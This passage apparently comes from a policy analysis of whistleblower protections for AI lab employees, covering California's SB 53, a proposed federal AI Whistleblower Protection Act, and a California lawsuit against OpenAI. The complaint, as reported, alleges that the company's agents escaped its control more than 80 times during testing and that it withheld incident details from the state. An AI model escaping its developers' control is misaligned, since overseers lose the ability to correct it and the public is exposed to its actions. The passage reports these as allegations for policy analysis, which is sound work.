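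Neither route protects disclosures to an embedded evaluator. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who tells Apollo about a skipped test, even though OpenAI invited Apollo to look for such problems. Lawmakers could add evaluators to the list of permitted recipients when the lab has given them access and they are bound to keep its secrets. Under those conditions, a group could not receive a lab's trade secrets just by calling itself a safety organisation, as it could under a wider rule.

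Federal law offers less protection, as no single statute covers private employees who warn of a danger that isn't yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

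Employees may stay silent for fear of losing money, even when the law would protect them for speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, a risk few employees could afford. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

California's dispute with OpenAI shows why an attorney general might need insiders. The state sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint,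 OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. A covered employee who reasonably believes that OpenAI failed to report an incident as SB 53 requires can tell the attorney general without waiting for the company to answer.
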